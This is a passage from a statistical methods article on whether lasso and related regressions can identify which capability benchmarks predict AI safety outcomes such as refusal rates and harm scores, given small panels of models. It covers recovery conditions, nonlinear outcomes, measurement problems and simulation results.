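We therefore need to rule out only those errors d that satisfy this inequality and barely change the predictions. The restricted eigenvalue condition requires a positive number κ such that

(1/n) Σ_i (x_i·d)² ≥ κ² Σ_{j in J} d_j²

for every such d and every set J of at most k measures. Ordinary least squares needs the same kind of inequality for all d, which is impossible when p exceeds n.

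Under this condition, and with λ = Aσ√(log p / n) for a constant A above 2√2, Bickel and colleagues proved separate bounds for the different goals:

- The prediction error is at most 16A²σ² k log(p) / (κ²n).
- The squared coefficient error is of order σ² k log(p) / n, under a slightly stronger version of the condition.
- The number of selected measures is at most 64φk/κ², where φ is the largest variance of any principal component.

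The rate k log(p)/n is the most useful part. A researcher who knew the k relevant measures could run ordinary least squares on them and would have an average prediction error of σ²k/n on the panel. Not knowing which measures are relevant multiplies this error by roughly log p, apart from constants and the effect of correlation. Going from 20 candidate measures to 200 raises log p from 3.0 to 5.3, which increases the required number of models by about 77%. Doubling the number of relevant measures doubles the required number of models. In theory, the required number therefore grows fairly slowly as candidates are added, as long as they don't make κ smaller.

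The bound limits how many measures the lasso selects, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. It is also very loose, allowing 64 selected measures for each relevant one when κ = φ = 1.

For 15 models and 40 measures, the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the estimates. If σ² = 0.5, it requires λ to be above 0.99. With safety scaled to a variance of 1, the lasso would then drop every measure that didn't correlate almost perfectly with safety. Even if only three measures are relevant and κ is 1, its best possible value, the bound on prediction error is about 94 times the noise variance. The rate still describes how the difficulty grows with k, p and n.

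*A framework to characterize performance of LASSO algorithms* (Stojnic, 2013) gives the exact worst-case coefficient error instead of a loose bound, but only for independent normal measures and in the limit of infinitely large problems. Its main version of the lasso also needs the true value of Σ|b_j|, which no one studying AI models would know.

### Selecting exactly the right measures

For selection, the danger is an irrelevant measure that the relevant ones predict too well. Take an irrelevant measure j and regress it on the k relevant measures, which gives coefficients a_j1, …, a_jk. The irrepresentable condition is

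|a_j1 s_1 + … + a_jk s_k| < 1 for every irrelevant measure j

where s_i is +1 if relevant measure i has a positive effect on safety and −1 if it has a negative one. The gap between the largest of these sums and 1 is the margin. Uncorrelated measures have a margin of 1.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, shows that without noise, the lasso can select correctly only if no such sum exceeds 1 and λ is small enough not to set a relevant coefficient to zero. If correct selection fails without noise, there is little hope of achieving it with noise.

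Meinshausen and Bühlmann, for normal noise, and Zhao and Yu, for more general noise, had already proved that under conditions of this kind the probability of correct selection approaches 1 as n grows. Their results even let p grow exponentially with a power of n, provided k grows slowly enough. They did not establish the point at which selection starts to fail, which Wainwright did for uncorrelated, normally distributed measures. For large problems, the lasso succeeds if n is above

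2k log(p − k) + k + 1

and fails if n is below it, where log is the natural logarithm. With k = 3 and p = 20, this is 6 × 2.83 + 4, or about 21 models. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

| Relevant measures (k) | p = 20 | p = 40 | p = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 21 | 26 | 36 |
| 5 | 33 | 42 | 59 |

With p = 200, sparsity reduces the number of models needed from more than 200 under ordinary least squares to 36. With p = 20 and k = 3, it doesn't help, because it requires 21 models, and with that many ordinary least squares would have a unique answer anyway. Sparsity starts to reduce the number of models needed at p = 22 for three relevant measures and at p = 43 for five. The 18 models with complete scores in the study by Wang and colleagues would be enough for two relevant measures out of 20, but not for three.

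Selecting the correct nonzero coefficients from noisy data is much harder than recovering them exactly without noise. If n is a fixed fraction of p, the noise-free method can recover a number of nonzero coefficients that is also a fixed fraction of p. Wainwright proved that with noise, the probability of selecting that many correctly falls to zero as n and p grow.

### Why 21 models would not be enough

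The formula is asymptotic, so it describes the limit as k, p − k and n − k all tend to infinity. Wainwright checked it in simulations with 128, 256 and 512 measures, using 200 trials per setting. The probability of success rose from 0 near the predicted threshold, more steeply for larger problems. Even the sparsest simulations had about 13 relevant measures. With only three relevant measures, the transition is likely to be gradual, so 21 models would not guarantee success.

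The formula also leaves out the noise variance because it assumes strong signals. As n grows, λ must shrink towards zero but stay well above the chance covariances between irrelevant measures and the noise. The smallest relevant coefficient must remain much larger than λ.

A panel of 21 models can hardly satisfy this. Suppose that safety has variance 1, and that three uncorrelated measures with equal coefficients explain half of it. Each coefficient is then √(0.5/3), or about 0.41. To exclude 17 irrelevant measures, λ should be about √0.5 × √(2 log(17)/21), or 0.37. The estimates have a standard error of about 0.15, so the lasso would drop each relevant measure about 40% of the time.

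With the same coefficients and noise, a 90% chance of selecting exactly the right three measures requires about 78 models. This assumes that the 20 measures are perfectly uncorrelated within the panel, so a real panel would need more.

### What correlation does

Suppose all the measures correlate at 0.675, close to the average of 67.5% that Ren and colleagues found between capability benchmarks. Three of them matter, all with the same sign. Regressing an irrelevant measure on these three gives each a coefficient of 0.675/(1 + 2 × 0.675), or 0.287. The three coefficients add up to 0.862, so the margin is

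(1 − 0.675)/(1 + 2 × 0.675) ≈ 0.14

instead of 1. Selection remains possible in a large enough panel, but it takes far more models. Repeating the steps of Wainwright's proof with these correlations and p = 20 gives a rough requirement of 160 models, even with negligible noise, compared with 21 for uncorrelated measures. His general theorem for correlated measures is no help here, because it only places the threshold somewhere between 4 and about 38,000.

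The margin also depends on the signs of the true effects. If one of the three relevant measures has a negative effect and the other two have positive effects, two of the terms cancel and the margin rises to about 0.71. The lasso could therefore select correctly in one panel and incorrectly in another with identical capability scores, only because the true effects have different signs.

In other cases no number of models is enough. Suppose coding and maths each have a coefficient of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, while knowledge has no effect but correlates at 0.6 with both. The sum for knowledge is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which violates the condition. Even without noise, the lasso gives the following coefficients:

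| λ | Coding | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.002 |

The lasso includes knowledge because one unit of weight on it can replace 0.6 units on coding and 0.6 on maths, which lowers the penalty. As λ falls, the coefficients approach their true values, but the one on knowledge never reaches exactly zero. A study that reports only which capabilities the lasso selected would therefore wrongly include knowledge at any n, although the coefficients would show that it barely matters.

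Correlation between measures also makes the restricted isometry condition harder to satisfy. For a single relevant measure, Zhang's threshold at m = 2 requires that no two measures correlate above 0.707, and a uniform correlation of 0.675 narrowly meets it. For three relevant measures with the same uniform correlation, the condition fails at every m, even if we rescale the measures to make it as easy as possible to satisfy. The lasso might still estimate the coefficients well, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

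### What can be checked on a real panel

The simplest check uses the largest correlation between any two measures. Bickel and colleagues show that the restricted eigenvalue condition holds for the lasso with k relevant measures if this correlation is below 1/(7k), which is 0.14 for one relevant measure and 0.048 for three. Capability benchmarks clearly fail this test. Most panels of unrelated measures would fail too, because 40 truly uncorrelated measures on 15 models would typically include a pair that correlates above 0.7 by chance. The test is stricter than necessary, so the condition may still hold when the test fails.

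A more informative check is to look for small groups of measures that nearly duplicate one another. The restricted eigenvalue condition implies that no 2k measures are linearly dependent. After centring, 15 models support at most 14 linearly independent measures, so the condition can't hold for k above 7. For k = 3 and p = 40, the check covers about 3.8 million groups of six, which is feasible by computer. Any group that passes only narrowly identifies benchmarks that the data can't separate.

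Including the same benchmark twice violates the condition. Bickel and colleagues point out that the inequality has to hold only for the true set of relevant measures, so duplicates do no harm if both are irrelevant. But we can't tell from the panel alone whether they are.

The irrepresentable condition has the same problem, because nobody can compute its margin for the true set of relevant measures without already knowing that set and its signs. Using the set that the lasso selected would assume what the check is supposed to establish. But a researcher can compute the margin exactly for any proposed set and signs. With 20 measures, there are 1,140 possible sets of three. Each set needs four calculations, one for each sign pattern, since reversing all the signs leaves the margin unchanged. If nearly all of the 4,560 margins are comfortably positive, correlation between measures is unlikely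 to be the main obstacle to selection. If many are negative, there is little reason to trust a list of selected capabilities.

These calculations describe correlations in the current panel, and a small panel is weak evidence about whether they will persist. With 15 independent models and normally distributed scores, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.85. A positive margin may therefore disappear with more models.

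Researchers sometimes prove the restricted eigenvalue condition from assumptions about where their data came from. *Predicting sparse circle maps from their dynamics* (Krahmer, Kühn and Sissouno, 2019) does this for the problem of recovering a system's equation from observations of one path. The researchers didn't choose which states to observe, and the correlations among their variables depended on the unknown equation. They still proved the condition by assuming that the system visits every region of its space with at least some minimum probability density. Their guarantee requires more observations when this minimum is lower.

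An equivalent assumption for AI models would be that developers build enough models with every combination of strengths, including models that are strong at coding but weak at maths. That is hard to believe because benchmark scores are highly correlated.

Researchers also can't confirm from the panel how many measures are relevant (k), or that the smallest relevant coefficient is large compared with the noise. They can assume values for k, that coefficient and the noise, and calculate how many models they would need. The calculation can show that a panel is too small under those assumptions, but a favourable result is only as reliable as the assumed values.

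## Theory: when the relationship is not linear or the data are not Gaussian

The theorems on sparse recovery assume that safety is a weighted sum of capabilities plus noise. A refusal rate cannot follow that equation exactly, because a weighted sum can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Linear regression can still estimate the relative weights correctly if the capability scores have a suitable joint distribution.

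### One weighted sum inside an unknown curve

Assume that safety depends on capabilities only through one weighted sum, which an unknown curve f turns into the outcome:

y_i = f(x_i·b) + e_i

Statisticians call this a single-index model and f its link function. The data can determine the ratios of the coefficients, such as whether coding matters twice as much as maths, but not their overall size, because doubling b and stretching f to twice its width gives the same outcomes. We can therefore scale b so that x_i·b has variance 1.

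Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, credit the central result to the statistician David Brillinger. If the measures are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal curve, then least squares on a large enough panel gives the coefficients μb, with

μ = E[f(g)g]

where g is a standard normal variable. Since μ multiplies every coefficient equally, the ratios are correct. For a smooth curve, μ is simply the average slope of f. The argument has four steps:

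1. Let g be the weighted sum x·b, which is standard normal.
2. Split each measure x_j into c_j g + r_j, where c_j is its covariance with g and r_j is uncorrelated with g. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so r_j is independent of g.
3. The outcome depends on the capabilities only through g. Its covariance with x_j is therefore c_j E[f(g)g] = μc_j, and r_j contributes nothing.
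4. If safety were the linear function μg plus noise, these covariances would also be μc_j. Least squares uses the outcome only through its covariances with the measures, so it returns μb in both cases.

Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, prove that, like least squares, logistic regression and many outlier-resistant methods recover b up to scale, even if the researcher assumes the wrong curve.

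Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, extend it to the lasso. They write the outcome as μ(x·b) + z, where z is whatever the straight line misses. This z depends on the capabilities, but it is uncorrelated with them, and that turns out to be enough to treat it as noise. If n is larger than a constant times k log(p/k), then with high probability the length of the coefficient error is at most a constant times

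(σ√(k log(p/k)) + η)/√n

Here σ² is the average of z², and η² is the average of z²g², which gives more weight to models far from the mean. For a safety test that records only pass (+1) or fail (−1), with the threshold at the panel average, μ is √(2/π), or 0.80, and σ² is 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. So even if the test has no noise, 36% of the variance in its results acts as noise in the regression.

This version of the lasso caps the sum of absolute coefficients instead of using λ. The required number of models is on the order of k log(p/k) when the cap matches the true scaled sum, but it can rise to the order of p if the cap is looser.

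The conditions for selecting the right measures are also no weaker when the curve is unknown. Neykov, Liu and Cai (2015), in *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models*, prove that the lasso finds the relevant measures and their signs when the measures are Gaussian and satisfy the irrepresentable condition. *Finite-Smoothing Efficiency and Inference in Single-Index Models* (2026) uses this result to choose measures with one part of the data, then estimates with a separate part of about the same size. With 20 AI models, each part would have about ten.

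### Four outcomes, one regression

The single-index result applies to many curves, but μ can be zero, and some outcomes depend on more than one weighted sum. The table shows what linear regression gives in an unlimited, noise-free panel when coding (c) and maths (m) are independent standard normal variables.

| True outcome | Coefficient on coding | Coefficient on maths | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
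| S-curve of 0.8c + 0.6m | 0.17 | 0.12 | 98% |
| c² | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| c × m | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Smaller of c and m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |

The S-curve is 1/(1 + e^−u), the same kind of curve that observational scaling laws use. Its μ is about 0.21, so both coefficients shrink but their ratio stays at 4 to 3.

With c², models at both extremes have high outcomes, so the upward slope on the right cancels the downward slope on the left. A researcher would conclude that coding is unrelated to safety even though it determines safety completely. *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors* (2017) notes that the lasso fails in this way for every even function, meaning one that gives the same value at u and −u. In *The Mismatch Principle*, Genzel and Kutyniok (2018) point to an alternative called lifting, which estimates a table of the products b_i b_j instead of the list b. Lifting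 works for even functions but needs more observations when b is sparse. With 20 measures, the table has 210 distinct entries.

The coefficient is exactly zero only if the panel is centred on the bottom of the U, which would be a coincidence. If the outcome is −(x − a)², where a is the ideal level, the coefficient is 2a, which is positive when the average model is below the ideal and negative when it is above. Some behaviour probably follows such a curve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) studies propensities, tendencies such as risk aversion where both too much and too little can cause failure. It models success as likely only inside an ideal band. In experiments on six families of language models, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI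 Propensity Measurement* (2026), argues that comparing a model's capabilities with a task's demands isn't enough to predict behaviour. If so, a regression on capabilities alone omits something important, whatever curve it uses.

The last row of the table is a weakest-link outcome, which researchers also use in simulations. The regression predicts (c + m)/2 − 1/√π, where 1/√π is about 0.56. It therefore predicts −0.56 both for a model at (2, −2), whose true value is −2, and for an average model at (0, 0), whose true value is 0.

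Correlation between capabilities makes this problem harder to notice. If coding and maths correlate at 0.675, the linear regression explains 93% of the variance, because most models are about equally good at both. The large errors then occur only for the rare models that are much better at one than the other, and a panel of 20 may not include any.

### Harm that needs both ability and willingness

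A model that can write malware but always refuses does no harm, and neither does one that agrees but can't write it. Harm is therefore closer to a product than to a sum. Some safety scores are products by construction. StrongREJECT, a method in which a language model grades answers to harmful requests, computes

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/2

where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) both use this formula.

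The linear coefficients of such a product are rarely zero in practice, because ability and willingness are positive and so don't average zero. If the two are independent, the coefficient on ability equals the panel's average willingness. One more unit of ability then adds 0.1 units of harm in a panel of cautious models with an average willingness of 0.1, but 0.6 units in a panel with an average of 0.6. Two studies could therefore produce different estimates of how dangerous a capability is only because one included more models with weak safety training.

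Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, similarly describe capability as magnifying a model's existing safety profile. They tested eight models on 375 harmful and 60 benign tasks with 53 simulated tools. The harmful tasks varied in length and in how well they concealed the malicious goal. In one condition the model chose its own tools, and in the other the researchers supplied the correct tool at each step. They recorded how often each model refused and what share of the harmful steps it carried out.

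The paper's main evidence is a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-235B, rated the two most capable models in the study. When choosing its own tools, the Instruct version refused 74% of the harmful tasks, and its overall harm score was 0.24. The Thinking version refused 27% and had a harm score of 0.69. This shows that capable models can differ greatly in safety, but showing magnification would require models that are equally willing to do harmful tasks and differ in capability. The paper also shows capability only as the colour of points on a plot, without defining the score behind it.

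If the harm score averages over all harmful tasks and refused tasks add nothing to it, it equals the share of tasks a model did not refuse times its average score on those tasks. That average is about 0.95 for both large Qwen models and 0.94 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B, so nearly all of the difference in harm score between these three comes from willingness rather than ability. The simulation may explain this, because its tools returned prepared outputs and the score counted whether a model took a harmful step, not how well the step would have worked.

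Eight models are also too few to test for magnification properly. A regression with a constant, capability, willingness and their product has four coefficients, which leaves four degrees of freedom to estimate the noise.

Ma and colleagues also suggest that some agents look safer on long tasks only because they fail to plan them, and that this failure shows up as a refusal. That may be true of particular tasks, but when the researchers removed most of the planning by supplying the correct tools, the overall refusal rate rose for all eight models. If failed planning caused most of the refusals, the rate should have fallen.

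When a score is a product and its parts are available separately, it is better to fit one regression to the refusal rate and another to the quality of the answers that models do give. The second regression has little data for cautious models, since a model that refuses 98% of 200 requests gives only four answers. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but a model that does no harm scores zero, and zero has no logarithm.

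### Capability scores that are not Gaussian

Duan and Li show that the single-index result holds for non-Gaussian measures as long as, among models with the same weighted sum g, the average score on every measure is a straight-line function of g. All elliptical distributions, including some with heavy tails, have this property. A panel that mixes general-purpose models with coding specialists probably lacks it, because average maths scores may rise with g and then fall once specialists outnumber the general-purpose models at higher g.

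For measures without this property, Duan and Li bound the angle θ between the true coefficients and the ones that least squares finds in an unlimited panel:

sin² θ ≤ v(1 − R²) / (R²(1 − v))

R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. v measures how far the averages depart from straight lines, and is zero when they follow straight lines. In the worked example, two independent measures have uniform distributions and true weights of 1 and 1/3, which gives v = 2/27. The largest possible angle between the estimated and true weights is then 58 degrees at an R² of 0.1 and 16 degrees at 0.5. If the curve never changes direction, as when more ability always means more harm, the angle can't exceed 12.5 degrees. In that worst case, the curve is flat in the middle and steep at both ends, and the regression estimates the weights as 1 and 0.6.

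With few models, random error will usually be larger than this bias. Duan and Li calculate that the two are about equal when n is (p − 1)(1 − v)/v. For v = 2/27, that is about 50 models with five measures and about 240 models with 20 measures. With 18 models, the small sample is therefore a larger source of error than non-Gaussian scores, unless the scores are extremely non-Gaussian.

Scores that take only two values are an extreme case. Suppose coding and maths tests each give +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, and safety is the sign of coding + ½ maths. Coding always determines that sign, so the safety outcomes are the same as if maths had no weight. Genzel and Kutyniok use an example like this to show that no method can recover the weight of ½, however large the sample.

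They also note that it is sometimes possible to find which measures matter even when the ratios of their coefficients can't be estimated. If the measures are independent, an irrelevant one is unrelated to the outcome and gets a coefficient of zero, whatever its distribution. Capability benchmarks are strongly correlated, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

One remedy is to reweight the models so that their benchmark scores look elliptically distributed. *Locally Linear Generalized Single Index Regression* (2026) describes an estimator by Newey and Ruud that weights each observation by the ratio of an elliptical density to the density of the actual data. But 20 models are far too few to estimate a density over 20 measures, and very unequal weights would reduce the effective number of models further. This remedy is realistic only after researchers reduce the benchmarks to one or two summary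 scores.

These problems matter less when the goal is only prediction. *Optimal Linear Prediction and Estimation* points out that the best linear predictor exists even if the true relationship is not linear and the variables are not Gaussian, and that its errors are uncorrelated with the measures. But those errors may be large for particular kinds of models, as the weakest-link example shows.

### Floors, ceilings and measurement error

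Many models refuse every request on an easy safety test, and strong models may answer nearly every question on an old capability benchmark. The two cases have different consequences.

A limit on the safety outcome mainly reduces the information in the data. If the measures are Gaussian and safety is linear between the two limits, μ equals the share of models between them. For example, if 40% of the models refuse everything and the rest fall between the limits, all coefficients shrink to 60% of their true size, but their ratios stay the same.

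A ceiling on a capability score can create false relationships. Suppose safety depends only on coding ability, maths correlates with coding at 0.675, and the better half of the models all get the maximum score on the coding benchmark. The benchmark cannot distinguish between those models, but their maths scores still partly indicate how well they code. The regression therefore gives maths a positive coefficient. Random error in the coding scores has the same effect. The table gives the standardised coefficients for an infinitely large panel of models whose scores are all normally distributed apart from the ceiling.

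| Coding scores | Coefficient on coding | Coefficient on maths | λ needed for the lasso to drop maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 | any above 0 |
| Half the models at the ceiling | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 20% of the variance is error | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

A larger panel doesn't remove this bias, and the penalty that would get rid of maths also shrinks the coding coefficient a lot.

Researchers usually handle outcomes at a floor or ceiling with a binomial model and a logit link. The model treats each response as a draw that is a refusal with probability q, and sets log(q/(1 − q)) equal to the weighted sum, so predictions stay between 0 and 1. If the measures are Gaussian, Li and Duan's result implies that the logit link isn't needed to get the ratios between the weights right. But the model predicts better near the limits and treats noise more suitably.

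The binomial model has two problems when n is small. With a pass/fail outcome and at least as many measures as AI models, some combination of measures will separate the passes from the failures perfectly. The unpenalised coefficients then grow without limit, so the fit needs a penalty. The binomial model also treats 18 AI models with 500 prompts each as 9,000 independent trials, which makes its standard errors far too small unless the researcher adds a separate noise term for each AI model.

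A simpler approach is to transform each rate to log((r + ½)/(m − r + ½)), where r is the number of harmful responses among m, and then run an ordinary lasso. The ½ avoids the logarithm of zero, but the transformed score is very sensitive to single responses when r is near zero. With 50 prompts, going from 0 harmful responses to 1 changes the score by 1.12, while going from 25 to 26 changes it by 0.08. One chance harmful response from a very safe model could therefore change the coefficients a lot.

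Improving the tests helps more than improving the formulas. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* counts a prompt as a hidden failure if a model gives no harmful response in the first five attempts but at least one within 25. If a model responds harmfully to a prompt 5% of the time, five attempts will miss the failure 77% of the time, and 25 attempts will miss it 28% of the time. More attempts can therefore reveal differences between models that all scored zero.

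Varying the severity of the prompts also helps. Genzel and Kutyniok discuss dithering, a signal-processing technique that randomly shifts the threshold of a yes/no measurement. If the shifts are spread evenly over a wide enough range, the average result is linear in the underlying quantity. By analogy, a safety test with prompts spread evenly from mild to extreme should have fewer models at the lowest or highest possible score than one with prompts of equal severity.

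The errors-in-variables lasso corrects for measurement error in the capability scores by subtracting the estimated error variances from the covariance matrix of the measures before fitting. The researcher has to know those variances, and repeated runs reveal only part of the error, because a benchmark can give consistent scores and still measure the intended capability poorly. When there are more measures than models (p > n), the subtraction also leaves some combinations of measures with negative variance. The squared-error criterion then has no minimum, so the method also needs a cap on the coefficients. Even with a single measure, the correction makes the estimate noisier. If 20% of the variance in the scores is error, dividing the coefficient by 0.8 removes the bias but raises its standard error by 25%.

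### One frontier model and a few outliers

In a panel of small and medium models, a single frontier model can be far ahead on every capability. Statisticians measure its influence by its leverage, the share of a change in its outcome that shows up in its fitted value. Suppose 14 models have capability scores with mean 0 and variance 1, and one more model scores 5. In a regression with one capability measure, the last model has a leverage of 0.65. If its safety score is 3 units away from the line fitted to the other 14, including it moves the line so close to it that its residual is only about 1.05.

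Huber loss, a common robust method, squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the effect of an unusual safety score. It is of little use against a frontier model with high leverage, which may never have a large residual. It works better against, say, a mid-sized model with a strange refusal policy. Li and Duan's theorem shows that such robust methods also preserve the ratios between coefficients. The researcher still has to decide which residuals count as large, which is difficult with only 15.

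Replacing capability scores with ranks would put the frontier model one rank above the next model and reduce its leverage from 0.65 to 0.24. But ranks discard the size of the gap between the two models, which may be the most informative thing in the panel if safety changes only at high capability. Ranks are also uniformly distributed, so the 12.5-degree error in Duan and Li's example applies to them.

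The theory tolerates extreme values better in the outcome than in the capability measures. Plan and Vershynin assume Gaussian capability measures but require little more of the outcome than a finite variance. Genzel and Kutyniok allow other distributions for the measures if their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. It is therefore sensible to report the coefficients with and without the most capable model. If they differ, we can't tell from the panel whether the relationship changes at the frontier or that one model is unusual.

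### Unequal noise and related models

A rate estimated from 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.07 if the true rate is 50%, and 0.04 if it is 10%. Least squares gives both estimates the same weight. This wastes information and makes the usual standard errors unreliable, but it doesn't bias the coefficients when the linear model is true.

The textbook remedy for unequal noise is to weight each model by the inverse of its noise variance. If the weights reflected only sampling error, a model with a 10% rate of harmful responses would get 2.8 times the weight of one with a 50% rate. A model with no harmful responses in 50 prompts would have an estimated error of zero and so an infinite weight. But most of the noise comes from other sources, such as developers' refusal policies. If these sources add a standard deviation of 0.15, the appropriate weights for rates of 10% and 50% differ by only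 about 13%. Equal weights are then good enough, and trying to estimate better ones from 15 models could easily make the results worse.

Dependence between models from the same developer is usually more serious. If those models share a refusal policy, the lasso may select whichever capability that developer's models are good at, and ordinary standard errors won't reveal the problem.

Group-level resampling addresses this by drawing whole developers at random, with replacement, and repeating the full analysis on each draw. Researchers can then report how often the lasso selected each capability. With the nine developers in Wang and colleagues' main panel, an average draw would contain only about six different developers, so the selections will vary a lot and the intervals will be imprecise. Giving each developer its own constant would remove the shared differences directly, but it would add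 eight coefficients and leave out all comparisons between developers.

### Why not add squares and products?

Adding squares and products of the measures would let a linear regression fit a U-shape or an interaction, where the effect of one capability depends on the level of another. But the number of candidate predictors grows quickly. Twenty measures, their 20 squares and their 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairwise products make 230 candidates, and forty measures make 860.

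Wainwright's sparsity threshold assumes uncorrelated Gaussian measures, and products of measures are neither. For three relevant terms, the threshold rises only from about 21 models with 20 candidates to about 37 with 230, but these figures can't be relied on when the candidates include products. If all capabilities correlate at 0.675, two products that share a capability, such as coding × maths and coding × planning, correlate at 0.78. Products also exaggerate outliers. A frontier model 3 standard deviations above the mean on every measure gets a value of 9 on all 190 products, so it would have even more leverage than it does without them.

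Researchers should at least subtract the mean from each measure before multiplying. If two independent, normal scores have mean 5 and standard deviation 1, each has a correlation of 0.70 with their raw product but none with their centred product. Some methods allow a product only if both of its components are already in the regression. This rule reduces the number of candidate products, but it would miss the pure product in the earlier table, whose components have no effect of their own.

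With 20 models, researchers can reasonably test at most one interaction, chosen in advance, such as ability times willingness. Even that test is likely to detect only a strong effect. If the interaction explains 5% of the variance that remains after the separate effects, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 155 independent models.

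## Simulations: how often the wrong capabilities are selected

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true coefficients, generates safety scores from them, runs a lasso and counts how many of the capabilities it selected were wrong. Nobody can count these mistakes in a real panel, even if the lasso predicts held-out models well, because the true coefficients are unknown.

That count holds only under the assumptions used to simulate the data. Researchers can't learn from a simulation how many capabilities affect the safety of real models, how noisy refusal rates are, or whether the relationship is linear. Most published simulations also use independent observations and normally distributed measures, which are much easier to analyze than a panel that includes six OpenAI models. A method that fails on such data will probably fail on a real panel, but success is much weaker evidence that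 it will work on one. Researchers can get closer to the real problem by keeping the panel's actual capability scores and inventing only the coefficients and the noise, including some noise shared by all of a developer's models.

### Good predictions, wrong capabilities

In the earlier example of 21 models and 20 measures, three equal coefficients explain half the variance in safety. If the measures are exactly uncorrelated within the panel, we can calculate the lasso's average results directly.

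| λ | Relevant measures selected (of 3) | Irrelevant measures selected (of 17) | Share of selections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 9% |

The lasso predicts best at a λ of about 0.16, where nearly two thirds of the measures it selects are irrelevant. A larger λ would remove most of them, but it would also shrink the three relevant coefficients, which would reduce predictive accuracy more than the false selections do. Cross-validation chooses λ by predictive accuracy, so it tends to choose one that is too small for selecting the right measures. No value of λ selects exactly the right three measures in more than about 19% of panels.

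Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, ran a much larger set of simulations. Best subset selection searches for the k measures that fit best, and forward stepwise selection adds one measure at a time. They also tested a relaxed lasso, which partly undoes the shrinkage:

relaxed coefficient = γ × lasso coefficient + (1 − γ) × refitted coefficient

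The refitted coefficient comes from least squares on the selected measures. With γ = 0.5, a lasso coefficient of 0.6 and a refitted coefficient of 0.9 average to 0.75.

The simulations used four sizes of problem:

| Observations (n) | Measures (p) | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

Neighbouring measures had a correlation of 0, 0.35 or 0.7. The signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the true weighted sum divided by the variance of the noise) ranged from 0.05 to 6, so a perfect regression would explain between 5% and 86% of the variance. Hastie and colleagues repeated each setting ten times and tuned every method on a separate validation set of n observations. They consider this about as precise as leave-one-out cross-validation.

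The lasso predicted better than best subset selection when the signal was weak, and worse when it was strong. With a correlation of 0.35 and five equal coefficients, the two methods predicted equally well at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.22 in the smallest problem and 0.42 in the one with 500 observations. With 1,000 measures, best subset selection often predicted worse than the lasso at every signal strength tested, although its solver was limited to three minutes for each subset size and could rarely confirm that it had found the best subset. Forward stepwise selection performed about as well as best subset selection and was far faster. The relaxed lasso did as well as or better than the other methods in nearly every setting.

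Hastie and colleagues report that, in their experience, regressions on noisy observational data rarely explain half the variance, and 20% is more typical. If safety outcomes are similar, the lasso or relaxed lasso is a better choice for prediction than best subset selection. But in simulations with 50 observations, 1,000 measures and a weak signal, every method predicted worse than the average outcome would have. The validation set was too small to tune the methods well, and a panel of 20 models would provide even less data.

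Hastie and colleagues counted how many measures each method kept but did not check whether they were the right ones, and they warn that a comparison of correct selection might give different results. The lasso consistently kept more measures than the other methods in the two problems with 10 and 100 measures. The lasso needs about 75 observations to identify five relevant measures out of 1,000, according to Wainwright's formula, even with strong signals, so no λ could reliably have selected the right five with 50 observations. *Sparse regression* (2020), which did assess false detections, rated integer optimisation, a way of solving the best-subset problem, and a relaxed version of it highest.

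### False selections with strong signals

The wrong measures can be selected even when signals are strong. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent measures. Of these measures, 200 had a coefficient of 4 and the rest had no effect, while the noise had a variance of only 1. The problem is easy enough that ordinary least squares almost always ranks the 200 relevant measures at the top.

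They then lowered λ gradually and recorded the order in which measures entered the lasso. Across 100 runs, the first irrelevant measure entered after an average of 32 of the 200 relevant ones, or 16%. By the time all 200 had entered, at least 22 irrelevant measures had too, and in some runs 54 had. On average, 15% of the measures selected by that point were irrelevant.

Shrinkage causes these errors. At a given λ, the coefficients of the selected measures are too small, so part of their effect stays in the residuals. With a hundred such measures, the remaining effects together act like noise, and some irrelevant measures correlate with it strongly enough by chance to be selected. Su and colleagues proved that if the share of relevant measures stays fixed as the problem grows, the lasso can't select nearly all of them unless at least a certain proportion of its selections are false. This holds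 for every λ, even with no noise in the data. Best subset selection doesn't shrink coefficients, and it can avoid the problem when signals are strong enough.

Ranking the measures by their individual correlations with the outcome, as many people do when they read a table of benchmark scores, has the same weakness. The effects of the other relevant measures act as noise. With three equal, independent effects and 20 models, this noise has a standard deviation of about a third of each effect, even without noise in the safety scores.

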